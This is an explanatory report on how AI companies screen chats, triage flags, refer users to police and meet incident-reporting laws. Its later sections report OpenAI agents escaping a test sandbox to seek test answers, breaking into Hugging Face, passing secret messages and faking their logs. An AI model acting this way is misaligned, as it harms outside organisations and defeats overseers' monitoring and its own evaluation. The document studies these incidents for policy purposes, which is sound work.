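Companies may resist because such reports could give them a reputation for unsafe agents. Chan and colleagues suggest confidential reporting, as in aviation, but expect that holding companies accountable will take some government action. They leave open who should respond when the agent runs on a private computer and no company operates it.

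A witness report also raises the privacy problem, for both the user and the pharmacy. If the shopping agent reports the pharmacy's wrong dose, it reveals that its user was buying medicine for a small child, and it passes on what the pharmacy's agent wrote without the pharmacy's consent. The parent has a strong claim to privacy, though the pharmacy's claim to keep a dangerous dose secret may be weak. The agent could omit the purchase and report only the product, the two figures and the time, which is enough for the pharmacy to find the exchange in its records.

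## Screening conversations and sorting what is flagged

A developer can look for problems by running separate programs over users' conversations, without waiting for its chatbot or another company's agent to report them. OpenAI does this to look for signs of planned violence. But someone has to sort the flagged conversations, and if the problem is rare, nearly all of them can be false alarms even when the program is quite accurate.

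### From a fast classifier to a human reader

Checking every message with a large model would be slow and expensive, so developers screen messages with fast classifiers first and run slower programs only on those the classifiers flag.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the tools the company uses and what happens after something is flagged. The tools include classifiers, models that reason about a conversation, blocklists and hash matching. Hash matching reduces a file to a short code and compares it with the codes of known files, so it is good at finding copies of a known abuse image but cannot detect a newly typed threat.

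Trained reviewers then read the flagged text together with the surrounding conversation and any pattern in the user's earlier behaviour. They can dismiss the flag, act against the account or pass the case on for closer investigation. They need the context because "I'm going to kill him" may come from a novelist, a gamer or someone annoyed with his brother. Messages that look harmless individually can also be worrying when read together. OpenAI therefore uses "safety summaries", which keep track of signs of possible self-harm or harm to others over time. In OpenAI's internal tests, these summaries made little difference to everyday chats.

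Human attention is the scarcest resource in this process. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing content in millions of ChatGPT messages. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reported from leaked documents that other people read users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models, and that some of those prompts contain sensitive personal information.

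For some purposes, staff don't need to read individual conversations. A program can summarise each conversation without names and group similar summaries. Staff then see only the topic and size of each group that reaches a minimum size. They might learn, for example, that disputes about children's medicine doses have tripled since an update. Sidhu and colleagues note that periodic reviews of aggregated logs can reveal failures that real-time classifiers miss. But this kind of analysis can't help someone in immediate danger, and the minimum size would hide a wrong dose that reached only three families.

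### Why most flags for a rare problem are false

About 0.01% of ChatGPT messages, or 100 in a million, show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). A screening program that caught 90% of these and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would find 90 real cases in a million messages and raise 9,999 false alarms. Its precision, the share of flagged messages that are real cases, would be 0.9%, so a reviewer would have to read about 112 flagged messages to find one real case.

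A program that handles 99% of harmless messages correctly sounds accurate, but there are almost 10,000 harmless messages for every real case. The general formula is:

precision = (p × r) ÷ (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of messages with a real problem, r is the share of those the program catches (its recall), and f is the share of the other messages it wrongly flags (its false-alarm rate). When p is tiny, precision depends mostly on f. Cutting f from 1% to 0.01% raises precision to about 47%.

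The table compares this with two other ways to improve precision. One is to have a slower program check the flags, assuming it also keeps 90% of the real cases and wrongly keeps 1% of the others. The other is to judge everything a user writes in a week instead of single messages. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly users show these signs, seven times the share of messages that do.

| What the program examines | False-alarm rate | Real cases | Caught | False alarms | Precision |
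|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million messages | 1% | 100 | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 1 million messages | 0.01% | 100 | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| 1 million messages, with a second check of the flags | 1% at each step | 100 | 81 | 100 | 45% |
| 1 million users over a week | 1% | 700 | 630 | 9,993 | 5.9% |

The second check nearly matches the much better classifier, though it misses nine more real cases. It works this well only if the two programs make unrelated mistakes, and both might wrongly flag a short story about a man who hears voices. Judging a whole week of messages helps less, and it requires a program to combine everything a person wrote.

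These differences determine how many reviewers the company needs. If a chatbot received a billion messages a day, the program in the first row would produce about 10 million flags. At 200 flags per reviewer per day, the company would need about 50,000 reviewers. With a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, it would need about 950.

The precision a company needs depends on what it does with a flag. OpenAI switches some sensitive conversations to models it considers safer, and a user who gets a slightly more careful reply by mistake loses very little. But banning people or calling the police when only 0.9% of flags are correct would be indefensible.

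False alarms can also distort estimates of how common a problem is. In the table's second row, the program flags 190 messages in a million although only 100 are real cases, so a company that counted flags would get an estimate nearly twice the true number. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can significantly change its numbers. Experts can't always settle the doubtful cases either. When clinicians rated ChatGPT's replies in sensitive conversations as desirable or undesirable, they agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time. The classifier analysis of Allan Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT also lacks a false-alarm rate.

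### The arithmetic for self-reports of factual errors

Factual errors are far more common than signs of psychosis, so a self-report about an error is more likely to be right. But there would also be many more reports. Suppose a chatbot gives a million answers and:

- 2% of them (20,000) contain a factual error
- the chatbot recognises and reports a quarter of those errors (5,000)
- it also wrongly reports 1% of its correct answers (9,800)

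The developer receives 14,800 self-reports, and 34% of them are real. That is nearly 40 times the precision of the first program in the table, though both have the same false-alarm rate. But these results depend heavily on the assumptions. At the rates of OpenAI's confession-trained model (93% of errors caught, 21% of correct answers wrongly flagged), the million answers would produce 224,400 self-reports, and 8% of them would be real.

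Even with the more favourable assumptions, a chatbot that gives 100 million answers a day would send about 1.5 million self-reports a day. If 100 reviewers each checked 100 reports a day, they would cover 0.7% of them. Checking a fact can also take longer than recognising a threat, because the reviewer may have to look up the right answer. The company therefore has to count most self-reports or sample them, and have people read only a few.

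Software can count self-reports by subject and model version, but a rising count has several possible causes. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* separates how often people use a system, how often each use causes harm, and how readily someone reports the harm. Suppose self-reports about children's medicines double after an update. Twice as many parents may be asking because it is winter, which the company can check by dividing the reports by the number of conversations on that subject. Or the new version may make no more mistakes than the old one but admit them more often. Retraining can, by chance, greatly change how often a model admits mistakes, as Feng and colleagues found with their puzzle-solving models.

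When self-reports rise, the chatbot may be making more errors or reporting more of the ones it makes. To find out which, the company also has to check some answers that the chatbot did not report. In the example, the 985,200 unreported answers contain 15,000 errors, so a random sample of 4,000 should include about 61. If self-reports double while the errors in such samples stay at around 61, the chatbot is probably reporting a larger share of its errors. If both rise sharply, its answers have probably got worse. The checking is tedious, but without it the company can't know how many errors the chatbot fails to report.

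A sample of the self-reports can be smaller. Checking 400 at random is enough to estimate the share of real errors to within about five percentage points, whether the total is 15,000 or 1.5 million. But a random sample is a poor way to find rare, dangerous errors. If 150 of the 1.5 million reports concern children's doses, a sample of 400 will probably include none of them. Software should first pick out reports on such subjects, so that people can read all 150.

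### What people notice and monitors miss

Developers would still need reports from people even if monitors improved. In the 2025 study of cloud services by Yan and colleagues, people reported 38.3% of the incidents. Sidhu and colleagues attribute this to systemic gaps in automated coverage.

The figure excludes failures that neither people nor monitors reported, so the monitors may have missed more than 38.3% of all failures.

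A developer should therefore keep reports from people in a separate queue from automatic flags. If reviewers took everything in order of arrival, ten letters from parents would be lost among 14,800 self-reports. The letters are also likely to be more informative per page, since a parent can report that the child went to hospital, which automatic monitoring cannot detect.

### Triage of the parent's report

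Suppose the sample report about the pharmacy's app has now arrived. A company could handle it in this order:

1. Grade the severity. A child spent a night in hospital and other parents may still be getting the same answer, so the case goes to the top. Severity comes before credibility because an unproven report of an overdose deserves a check sooner than a well-documented but harmless mistake.
2. Check the credibility. Staff use the conversation ID to find the logs, compare the dose with the package and repeat the question in new chats. The parent got the wrong dose in two chats out of ten, so a single correct answer doesn't refute the report.
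3. Look for duplicates. It is better to group reports by likely cause than by wording, because a faulty table could produce different wrong doses for different syrups. Staff should keep every account, since each may add a detail, and note how many people it covers. In *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, 12 database entries from 2025 about chatbots that encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, represented an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 cases.
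4. Name an owner at both the pharmacy and the developer. Otherwise each company may assume that the other is investigating.
5. Set a deadline according to the danger. Blocking dosage questions should take hours, even if finding the cause takes weeks.
6. Fix the cause and test the fix. If the pharmacy's table was wrong, someone corrects it and asks the original question many times, along with similar questions about other medicines. The same test should run again after each model update.
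7. Reply to the parent. If the report came from the chatbot, the result should go to whoever maintains the reporting tool, because repeated false alarms are a reason to adjust it.

If a chatbot reports an answer it has already withdrawn and the subject is harmless, the report could skip most of these steps. It should still be counted, and reviewers can re-examine the category if the count rises sharply.

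### When a company reports its user to the police

Screening can also flag a user as a possible danger to someone else. The company then has to decide whether to tell the police, usually without asking the user.

In 2025, OpenAI disclosed in *Helping people when they need it most* that a small team reviewed the conversations of users who seemed to be planning to harm others. The team could refer a case to the police if it found an imminent threat of serious physical harm, but the company did not refer cases of self-harm. Noor Al-Sibai described in Futurism an angry public reaction to the news that OpenAI was scanning chats and might pass them to the police.

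By April 2026 OpenAI's process had more stages. Cases with signs of serious real-world harm get a deeper investigation using structured criteria, and mental health and behavioural experts help with the difficult ones. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds an "imminent and credible risk" to others.

A case in Florida shows how such a referral can work. In March 2026, a 25-year-old man began telling ChatGPT about a breakup. His messages turned into threats to rape and murder his former girlfriend, and he wrote that he would kill her before the end of the month. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, according to IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by USA Today. In May, federal agents gave two months of his messages to the local sheriff's office. Officers checked on the woman, who had kept screenshots of his harassment, and arrested the man. In August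 he pleaded guilty to aggravated stalking, written threats to kill and unlawful use of a phone, and received eight years' probation.

The referral may have protected the woman, but it was slow. *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026) reports that the man made the threat in March. If so, his own deadline had passed by the time the sheriff's office received the chats. It is unclear how much of the delay occurred at OpenAI and how much at the FBI.

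The officers also received only the man's messages, not ChatGPT's replies. One officer found signs of rehearsal and planning in them. In a less obvious case, the chatbot's replies could matter a great deal, because they might show that the user was writing a story with the chatbot or that the chatbot had encouraged him.

### The account OpenAI banned before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, shot and killed her mother and half-brother at home. She then killed a teacher's aide and five pupils at the local secondary school before killing herself. The Government of British Columbia (2026) reports that 27 people were wounded.

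OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier. Its automated system had flagged the account in June 2025 and sent it to human reviewers, who considered whether she had broken the company's rules and whether to refer her to the police. They banned the account but did not refer her, because they "did not identify credible and imminent planning", according to a letter from OpenAI's vice-president Ann O'Leary that CP24 (2026) quotes. CP24 also cites a Wall Street Journal report that her posts, some of which described scenarios of gun violence, had alarmed staff.

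OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account for "furtherance of violent activities", according to Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026). But a lawsuit by victims' families alleges that the flag was for "gun violence activity and planning", as Michigan Public's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026) reports. If the families are right, reviewers had seen signs of planning, and their decision depended on whether the plan was credible and imminent.

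Despite the ban, she still had access to ChatGPT through a second account, which evaded the systems meant to stop banned users from returning. OpenAI discovered that account only after the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) published her name, and then gave the information to the police.

In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town of Tumbler Ridge, saying he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement to the account" (Futurism, *Too Little, Too Late*). Families filed seven lawsuits that month, and survivors filed 30 more at the start of September, according to The New York Times (2026). OpenAI has asked a US judge to send the lawsuits to Canada, arguing that the victims, the police officers and much of the evidence about causes are there (MLex, *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada*, 2026).

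On September 21 the province itself sued OpenAI in California, asserting that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). That may be true, but nobody has yet shown what the police would have done with a call in June 2025, months before the February attack. The coroner's inquest may help, since it will examine the role of AI, how the shooter got the weapons, and what mental health care was available, according to JURIST's *British Columbia chief coroner orders inquest into Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026).

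Outsiders can't judge the reviewers' decision without reading the conversations. The province's attorney general said OpenAI had refused to share them with her government (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). The province's premier, David Eby, said the police do have the transcripts.

### What OpenAI changed after the shooting

In her February 2026 letter, O'Leary said that OpenAI had revised its referral rules and would report the same account if it found it today. The company also promised a direct contact for the Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return.

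According to OpenAI, a case can now qualify under the revised criteria even if the user never mentions the target, means and timing of an attack. This makes sense, because people who plan violence have little reason to tell a chatbot all three. However, more innocent people could also qualify. The new rules would have covered one known killer, but this is weak evidence that they are good rules, since a rule to report every violent message would have covered her too. To judge them, we would also need to know how many other accounts from June 2025 would have been reported to the police, and that number is missing.

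OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, a little over two a day. It gave no breakdown of them, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). Rijo points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) that it also gave no baseline. Without one, readers can't tell from the number whether the company has become more cautious since the shooting. For comparison, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* reports that the company sent 126,597 reports, about 700 a day, to the US clearing house for child exploitation in the first half of the year.

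OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026). To be useful, the report would need to include how many accounts reviewers investigated, how long each referral took and how often the police found a real danger.

Eby wants Canada to set a national minimum threshold for reporting instead of letting each company choose its own. A person's chance of being reported would then depend less on which chatbot they use. But if the minimum were too low, every company would have to deal with many false alarms.

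### False accusations

Violent attacks are also rare, so most of the people reviewers refer to the police can turn out not to be attackers. Suppose reviewers examine 10,000 accounts with violent content, and ten belong to people who will attack someone. If the reviewers refer nine of those ten and 5% of the rest, the police receive about 509 names, of which fewer than 2% are future attackers.

That overstates the problem somewhat, because a referral can be justified even if no attack would have followed. The man in Florida was already stalking his former girlfriend, and his messages were not harmless even if, as his lawyer said, he owned no guns. But many of the other 500 might be novelists, people with a dark sense of humour, or people who said something vile on a bad night. A visit from armed officers can frighten or endanger them, especially during a mental health crisis.

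The police can reduce this harm by looking for other evidence first, as the Florida officers did when they spoke to the woman. The company can help by sending both sides of the relevant exchange and stating what its reviewers were unsure about. OpenAI lets users appeal enforcement decisions such as bans but describes no way to contest a referral, and someone could hardly contest a referral they didn't know about.

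### People who stop asking for help

A policy of calling the police could also silence people who would never hurt anyone. Some people have violent thoughts that horrify them, and may first mention those thoughts to a chatbot. If they expect to be reported to the police, they may say nothing, and the chatbot then can't suggest a doctor or a crisis line.

Fear of being reported to the police could also silence people who are a danger only to themselves. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.15% of weekly users, or 1,500 in every million, have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. If one in ten of them kept quiet out of fear, 150 people per million users would lose whatever help the chatbot could have offered. OpenAI's 2025 decision not to refer self-harm cases to the police helps only if users know about it, and headlines about scanned chats are much easier to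 remember than an exception in a long blog post.

Nobody knows how many people would stop talking about their problems, so this objection can't be used to decide where the threshold should be. But it is a good reason to state the threshold plainly and to use milder measures where they are enough. OpenAI may notify parents if its systems and reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress in a teenager who has a linked account, and in April 2026 it was preparing a feature that lets adults name a trusted contact. Both measures involve someone who knows the user, though for some users that person is part of the problem.

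OpenAI also plans to let ChatGPT end conversations with people who seem fixated on violence. This avoids falsely accusing anyone, but as with the ban in the Tumbler Ridge case, the user can open another account or switch to another company's chatbot.

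## When a report must go to a public authority

OpenAI largely decides when to tell the police about a user, but several governments now require AI companies to report some of the serious harm that their systems cause. Lawmakers wrote most of these rules for catastrophes or sensitive uses such as recruitment, so a chatbot's false answer rarely triggers them.

### Five reporting duties

| Law | Who must report | What counts | Deadline | Recipient | Status in December 2026 |
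|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incidents | 2, 10 or 15 days | A national authority, or the European Commission's AI Office | No practical effect before December 2, 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Developers of the largest general-purpose models | Serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days under the Code | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | In force |
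| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or an authority such as the police in the 24-hour cases | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Large developers of frontier models | The same four kinds | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Starts on January 1, 2027 |
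| China's 2023 generative AI measures | Companies offering generative AI to the public | Illegal content, and illegal use by customers | "Promptly" | The competent authorities | In force |

### The EU's two duties

The AI Act defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Sidhu and colleagues point out that this definition leaves out near misses. A company has 2 days to report a disruption of infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for any other serious incident. It may send an incomplete report first.

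Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, such as those for recruitment, education, migration or access to essential services, and AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The provider must make the report. This is the company that puts the system on the market under its own name, which could be the pharmacy rather than the developer of the model behind its app.

The EU has postponed the high-risk rules, which many older summaries say start on August 2, 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone systems and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products. Article 73 presumably has no practical effect until then, since it applies only to high-risk systems. Once it takes effect, the AI Office will receive reports on the systems it supervises. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says these include systems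 whose provider also developed the underlying model.

Article 55 already applies. It covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Their developers have had to report serious incidents "without undue delay" since August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce this since August 2, 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act. It sets the same three reporting deadlines as Article 73 and adds a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches. It also specifies that harm to health includes harm to mental health. After the first report, the developer sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

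### California's four kinds of incident

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and their developers must report:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or changes to them or theft of them, if this results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a "catastrophic risk"
- loss of control of a model, if this causes death or bodily injury
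- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also contribute to the incident in one of a few ways, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

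The 24-hour deadline applies when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, according to Mayer Brown (2025). A larger developer that fails to report can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million.

The report can be very short. Under the text of the law, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, the report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally. The sample report on the child's overdose contains much more.

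Published accounts of the US laws often conflict. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes SB 53 as covering only deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm, which leaves out the clause on deception. A California State Senate press release for the bill gave "major cyber-attacks" as an example of a reportable incident, but the four categories cover a cyberattack only if it meets their other conditions. The San Francisco Public Press described a version of New York's law that also covered events showing an increased risk of critical harm. Sidhu and colleagues report that the final amendments replaced that definition with California's. Illinois's law, SB 315, also uses California's definition, according to Arnold and Llerena's *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026).

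### China's complaint channel

China's Interim Measures for generative AI, which took effect on August 15, 2023, require a company that discovers illegal content in its chatbot's output to report it to the authorities. The company must also stop generating the content, remove it and correct the problem, for example by retraining the model. If customers use the service for illegal activities, the company must act against them, keep records and report this to the authorities too.

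The measures also require the company to give users an accessible way to complain. It has to publish its procedure and its time limits for replying, handle complaints promptly and tell people the result. The parent who reports a wrong dose would then have a deadline and a reply, which a thumbs-down doesn't provide. But the company sets its own time limit, and the measures don't require it to forward every complaint to the government.

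### Where members of the public can report

California accepts reports of critical safety incidents from anyone. The Office of Emergency Services page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to a portal where developers and members of the public can submit them confidentially. An ordinary user will rarely witness an incident such as the theft of a model's weights, and the parent could not explain why the overdose qualifies. The portal is more useful to employees and outside researchers.

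In the EU, anyone who believes a company has broken the AI Act can complain to a national market surveillance authority. A company that builds on someone else's general-purpose model, as the pharmacy does, can complain to the AI Office about the model's developer. Both complaints must allege a breach of the Act, and a false answer does not necessarily breach it. In China, users can complain directly to the authorities if they find that a service breaks the measures.

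Older reporting channels may suit the parent better. The FDA's MedWatch programme accepts reports of side effects and of mistakes in using a medicine, and medicines agencies in the EU also take patients' reports of harm from such mistakes. These channels weren't designed to find faults in chatbots, but they have staff who can judge whether 15 ml was dangerous.

### Four events under the five laws

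The table classifies four events under each law, assuming that the law applied where and when they happened. Three are familiar: ChatGPT's false claim that Arve Hjalmar Holmen had murdered his sons, the child's night in hospital, and Allan Brooks's three weeks of reinforced delusion. In the fourth, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, in July 2026.

| Event | EU, Article 73 | EU, Article 55 and the Code | California and New York | China |
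|---|---|---|---|---|
| False accusation of murder | No | Arguable, as a breach of data protection rights | No | Probably, because it damages a person's reputation |
| Hospital stay after a wrong dose | Probably not | Arguable, as serious harm to health | No | Unclear |
| Weeks of reinforced delusion | No | Arguable, as serious mental harm | No | Unclear |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | No | Probably, as a serious cybersecurity breach | Arguable, though California's officials say no | No |

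Article 73 does not apply in the first and third cases because a general chatbot is not a high-risk system. The pharmacy's app probably isn't one either. Even if the app's purpose made it a medical device, the child's injury would fall under the EU's separate rules on device incidents rather than Article 73.

Article 55 is harder to apply. Its definition includes harm that an AI system "indirectly" leads to, and a parent who follows a chatbot's dosage advice seems a fair example. But a developer could answer that the parent had the package and could have checked the dose, or that one night in hospital is not serious enough. In Brooks's case, it could dispute how serious the harm was and argue that he would have become ill anyway. According to the Council of the EU, the Commission was preparing guidance in November 2025 on serious incidents for providers of high-risk systems. The examples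 in that guidance may influence how people read the same words in Article 55.

California's law excludes all three chatbot cases, even the one in which a child suffered a bodily injury, because nobody stole the model or lost control of it, and the model did not deceive its developer. In China, the answer about Holmen would probably be illegal content because it violates his right to his reputation. A wrong dose is inaccurate and dangerous but not automatically illegal. The Chinese measures don't cover the break-in because they exclude systems that a company develops or tests without offering them to the public.

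### Why most hallucinations fall outside

If the same wrong dose put 60 children in hospital over one winter, the total would exceed SB 53's threshold of 50 people. But the law counts only injuries from a "single incident", and these would follow separate conversations in 60 homes. Even if a court treated the faulty model as one incident, the developer would have no duty to tell California, because giving a wrong dose is not on the law's list of what a model must do for a risk to count as catastrophic.

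Whether a report is required also depends on the type of harm. A voter who misses a deadline because of a chatbot loses a vote but suffers no injury, and a student who fails an exam or a tenant who relies on an invented legal rule is in much the same position. In the EU, they would have to show that someone breached an obligation that protects a fundamental right, which is hard to do over one false sentence. If the voter checks the date in time, the error is a near miss and doesn't have to be reported anywhere.

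The remaining obstacle is that the developer may not know about the incident. Under the EU's rules, the deadline runs from when the company becomes aware of the incident, and under SB 53 from its discovery. If the parent tells only the pharmacy, the developer can report nothing and still comply fully with the law.

In 2025 California passed a separate law on companion chatbots, SB 243, which comes somewhat closer to Brooks's case. From July 2027, operators must tell the state each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. But these figures count the company's referrals, so they would not include a user whose delusion the chatbot never recognised.

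Some of these gaps are sensible. About one in 20 answers in the election test contained a clear factual error, and no authority could read a report on each. Leaving out the child's hospital stay is much harder to justify. Such cases are rare enough to report and serious enough to investigate, and an authority would learn more about the product from one of them than from many reports of wrong film dates.

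### Whether OpenAI had to report the break-in

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI revealed that its own agents were responsible. The company had been testing the agents' hacking skills in a closed environment, but they escaped and looked for the answers to the test. One of the models had not been released to the public.

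At a legislative hearing on August 10, an official of the Office of Emergency Services testified that the event "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. Nobody had died or suffered a bodily injury, so only the clause on deception could apply. Arnold and Llerena had gone through its conditions in July:

1. The agents must have used deceptive techniques against OpenAI. The lawyers thought this possible, but nothing public showed whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.
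2. It must have happened outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour. This was arguably true, since OpenAI was testing for hacking and not for deception.
3. It must have shown a materially increased catastrophic risk. They considered this the hardest condition to meet, given the limited financial damage and the lack of injuries.

In late August, after the hearing, the research nonprofit METR published an independent investigation. According to Mission Local, it found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. This makes the first condition much easier to meet. The third is still disputable, although about 700 agents joining an attack on another company looks like fair evidence of increased risk. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at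 an AI company reportable.

Deciding whether the clause applied therefore required facts that emerged only from an investigation. Arnold and Llerena object to this design because a report is meant to produce such facts. METR's investigation covered only 18 days, and the researchers agreed not to examine how well OpenAI had responded.

There is no public sign that OpenAI filed a report under SB 53, and outsiders cannot check because these reports are confidential. KQED reports that a company spokesperson told Bloomberg that OpenAI had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, but does not name them. In the EU, the Code's 5-day deadline would probably have applied from the day OpenAI realised that its models were involved, but it is not public whether the AI Office received a report.

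Anthropic and Meta later disclosed that their models had also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. According to Mission Local, SB 53 did not cover those incidents either. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with the law.

### What California's lawsuit says about reporting

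California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued on November 16. According to Smalley's *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI officials told Bonta's office they had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It also alleges that the company refused to give details about "the full universe of incidents" it knew of.

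*California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI did hand over "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. The claims Smalley describes rest on unfair competition law and public nuisance, not on a missed SB 53 report, which fits the state's position that no report was due.

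OpenAI answered that it had published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the affected organisations. It also said the suit singled it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Both sides could be partly right. OpenAI published far more about the July incident than SB 53 would have required, but the state can't learn from that what happened in the others.

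SB 53 also requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. This covers only the assessments they make, so a company that does few of them has little to report. Arnold and Llerena warn that such a duty can reward companies for skipping assessments or doing them less rigorously, unless the law sets minimum requirements.

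### Proposals to close the gap

In August, in the last days of the legislative session, OpenAI itself asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training and evaluation. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the change would cover conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. That description closely fits the Hugging Face break-in, but the change would not help the child. Arnold and Llerena would go further by requiring reports of events that are unexpected, reveal advanced abilities in fields such as biology or hacking, or expose a failure of safety measures. They also want an agency to be able to adjust the list.

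CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, has a broader proposal, which combines three kinds of report:

- *Mandatory* reports come from organisations, which must tell an outside body about the incidents that regulations specify.
- *Voluntary* reports come from individuals and groups who have no duty to report but receive encouragement and clear guidelines.
- *Citizen* reports come from the public, journalists and watchdog organisations.

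In the overdose case, the developer might have to file a mandatory report, while the hospital doctor could file a voluntary one and the parent a citizen report. If all three used the same basic fields, an official could tell that they described the same event. CSET also proposes an independent agency to investigate the causes of significant incidents, as accident investigators do in transport. Such an agency could have examined how well OpenAI responded, which METR agreed not to do.

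A group of experts made a similar proposal in their final report to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who had commissioned it after vetoing SB 1047, an earlier AI safety bill. The report, published in June 2025, recommends an adverse event reporting system in which developers would have to report certain harms and users could report voluntarily. Existing agencies could then act on the findings within their own fields, so a pattern of wrong doses might go to a health regulator. SB 53 drew on the report and lets the public submit incidents, but the public form accepts only critical safety incidents, which excludes most of the harms users can see.

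Congress has moved more slowly. The AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act of 2024 would have had the National Institute of Standards and Technology add AI flaws to its vulnerability database, but it lapsed when that Congress ended. The June 2026 bill on standards for flaw reports and a central database will also lapse in early January unless it passes first. Standards and a database would make reports easier to compare, but they would still depend on someone submitting the reports.

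### Burden, liability and poor data

The usual objection to mandatory reports is the work they create. This objection is weak for frontier developers under SB 53, because a company of OpenAI's size could easily file 80 reports with four short entries each. It is much stronger for a small pharmacy that would have to investigate every complaint about its app. Arnold and Llerena suggest a brief notice first and a fuller report once the company has dealt with the problem, with periodic reports for less urgent events. A threshold such as hospital treatment would also reduce the number of reports.

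Liability is the more serious obstacle. OpenAI disclosed the break-in voluntarily and faced a lawsuit over it within four months. The suit concerns its safeguards and its answers to investigators, not the disclosure, but another company's lawyers may still conclude that silence is safer. Aviation addresses this problem by having separate bodies collect reports and impose penalties. Arnold and Llerena propose confidentiality and would let companies submit some information in anonymous, aggregated form. That would protect trade secrets and encourage companies to be candid, but a family whose child was injured would learn little from aggregated data.

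CSET found that voluntary reporting in US healthcare missed incidents and produced records that researchers could not compare, and it expects differing state rules to cause the same problems. California, New York and Illinois avoid part of this by sharing a definition, but it is so narrow that there may be almost no reports to compare.

From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report with anonymous totals of critical safety incidents. If the office keeps its reading of the law, the first report could correctly omit the Hugging Face break-in and perhaps show no incidents. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly because he thought it could give the public "a false sense of security", and an official report of zero incidents could do the same.
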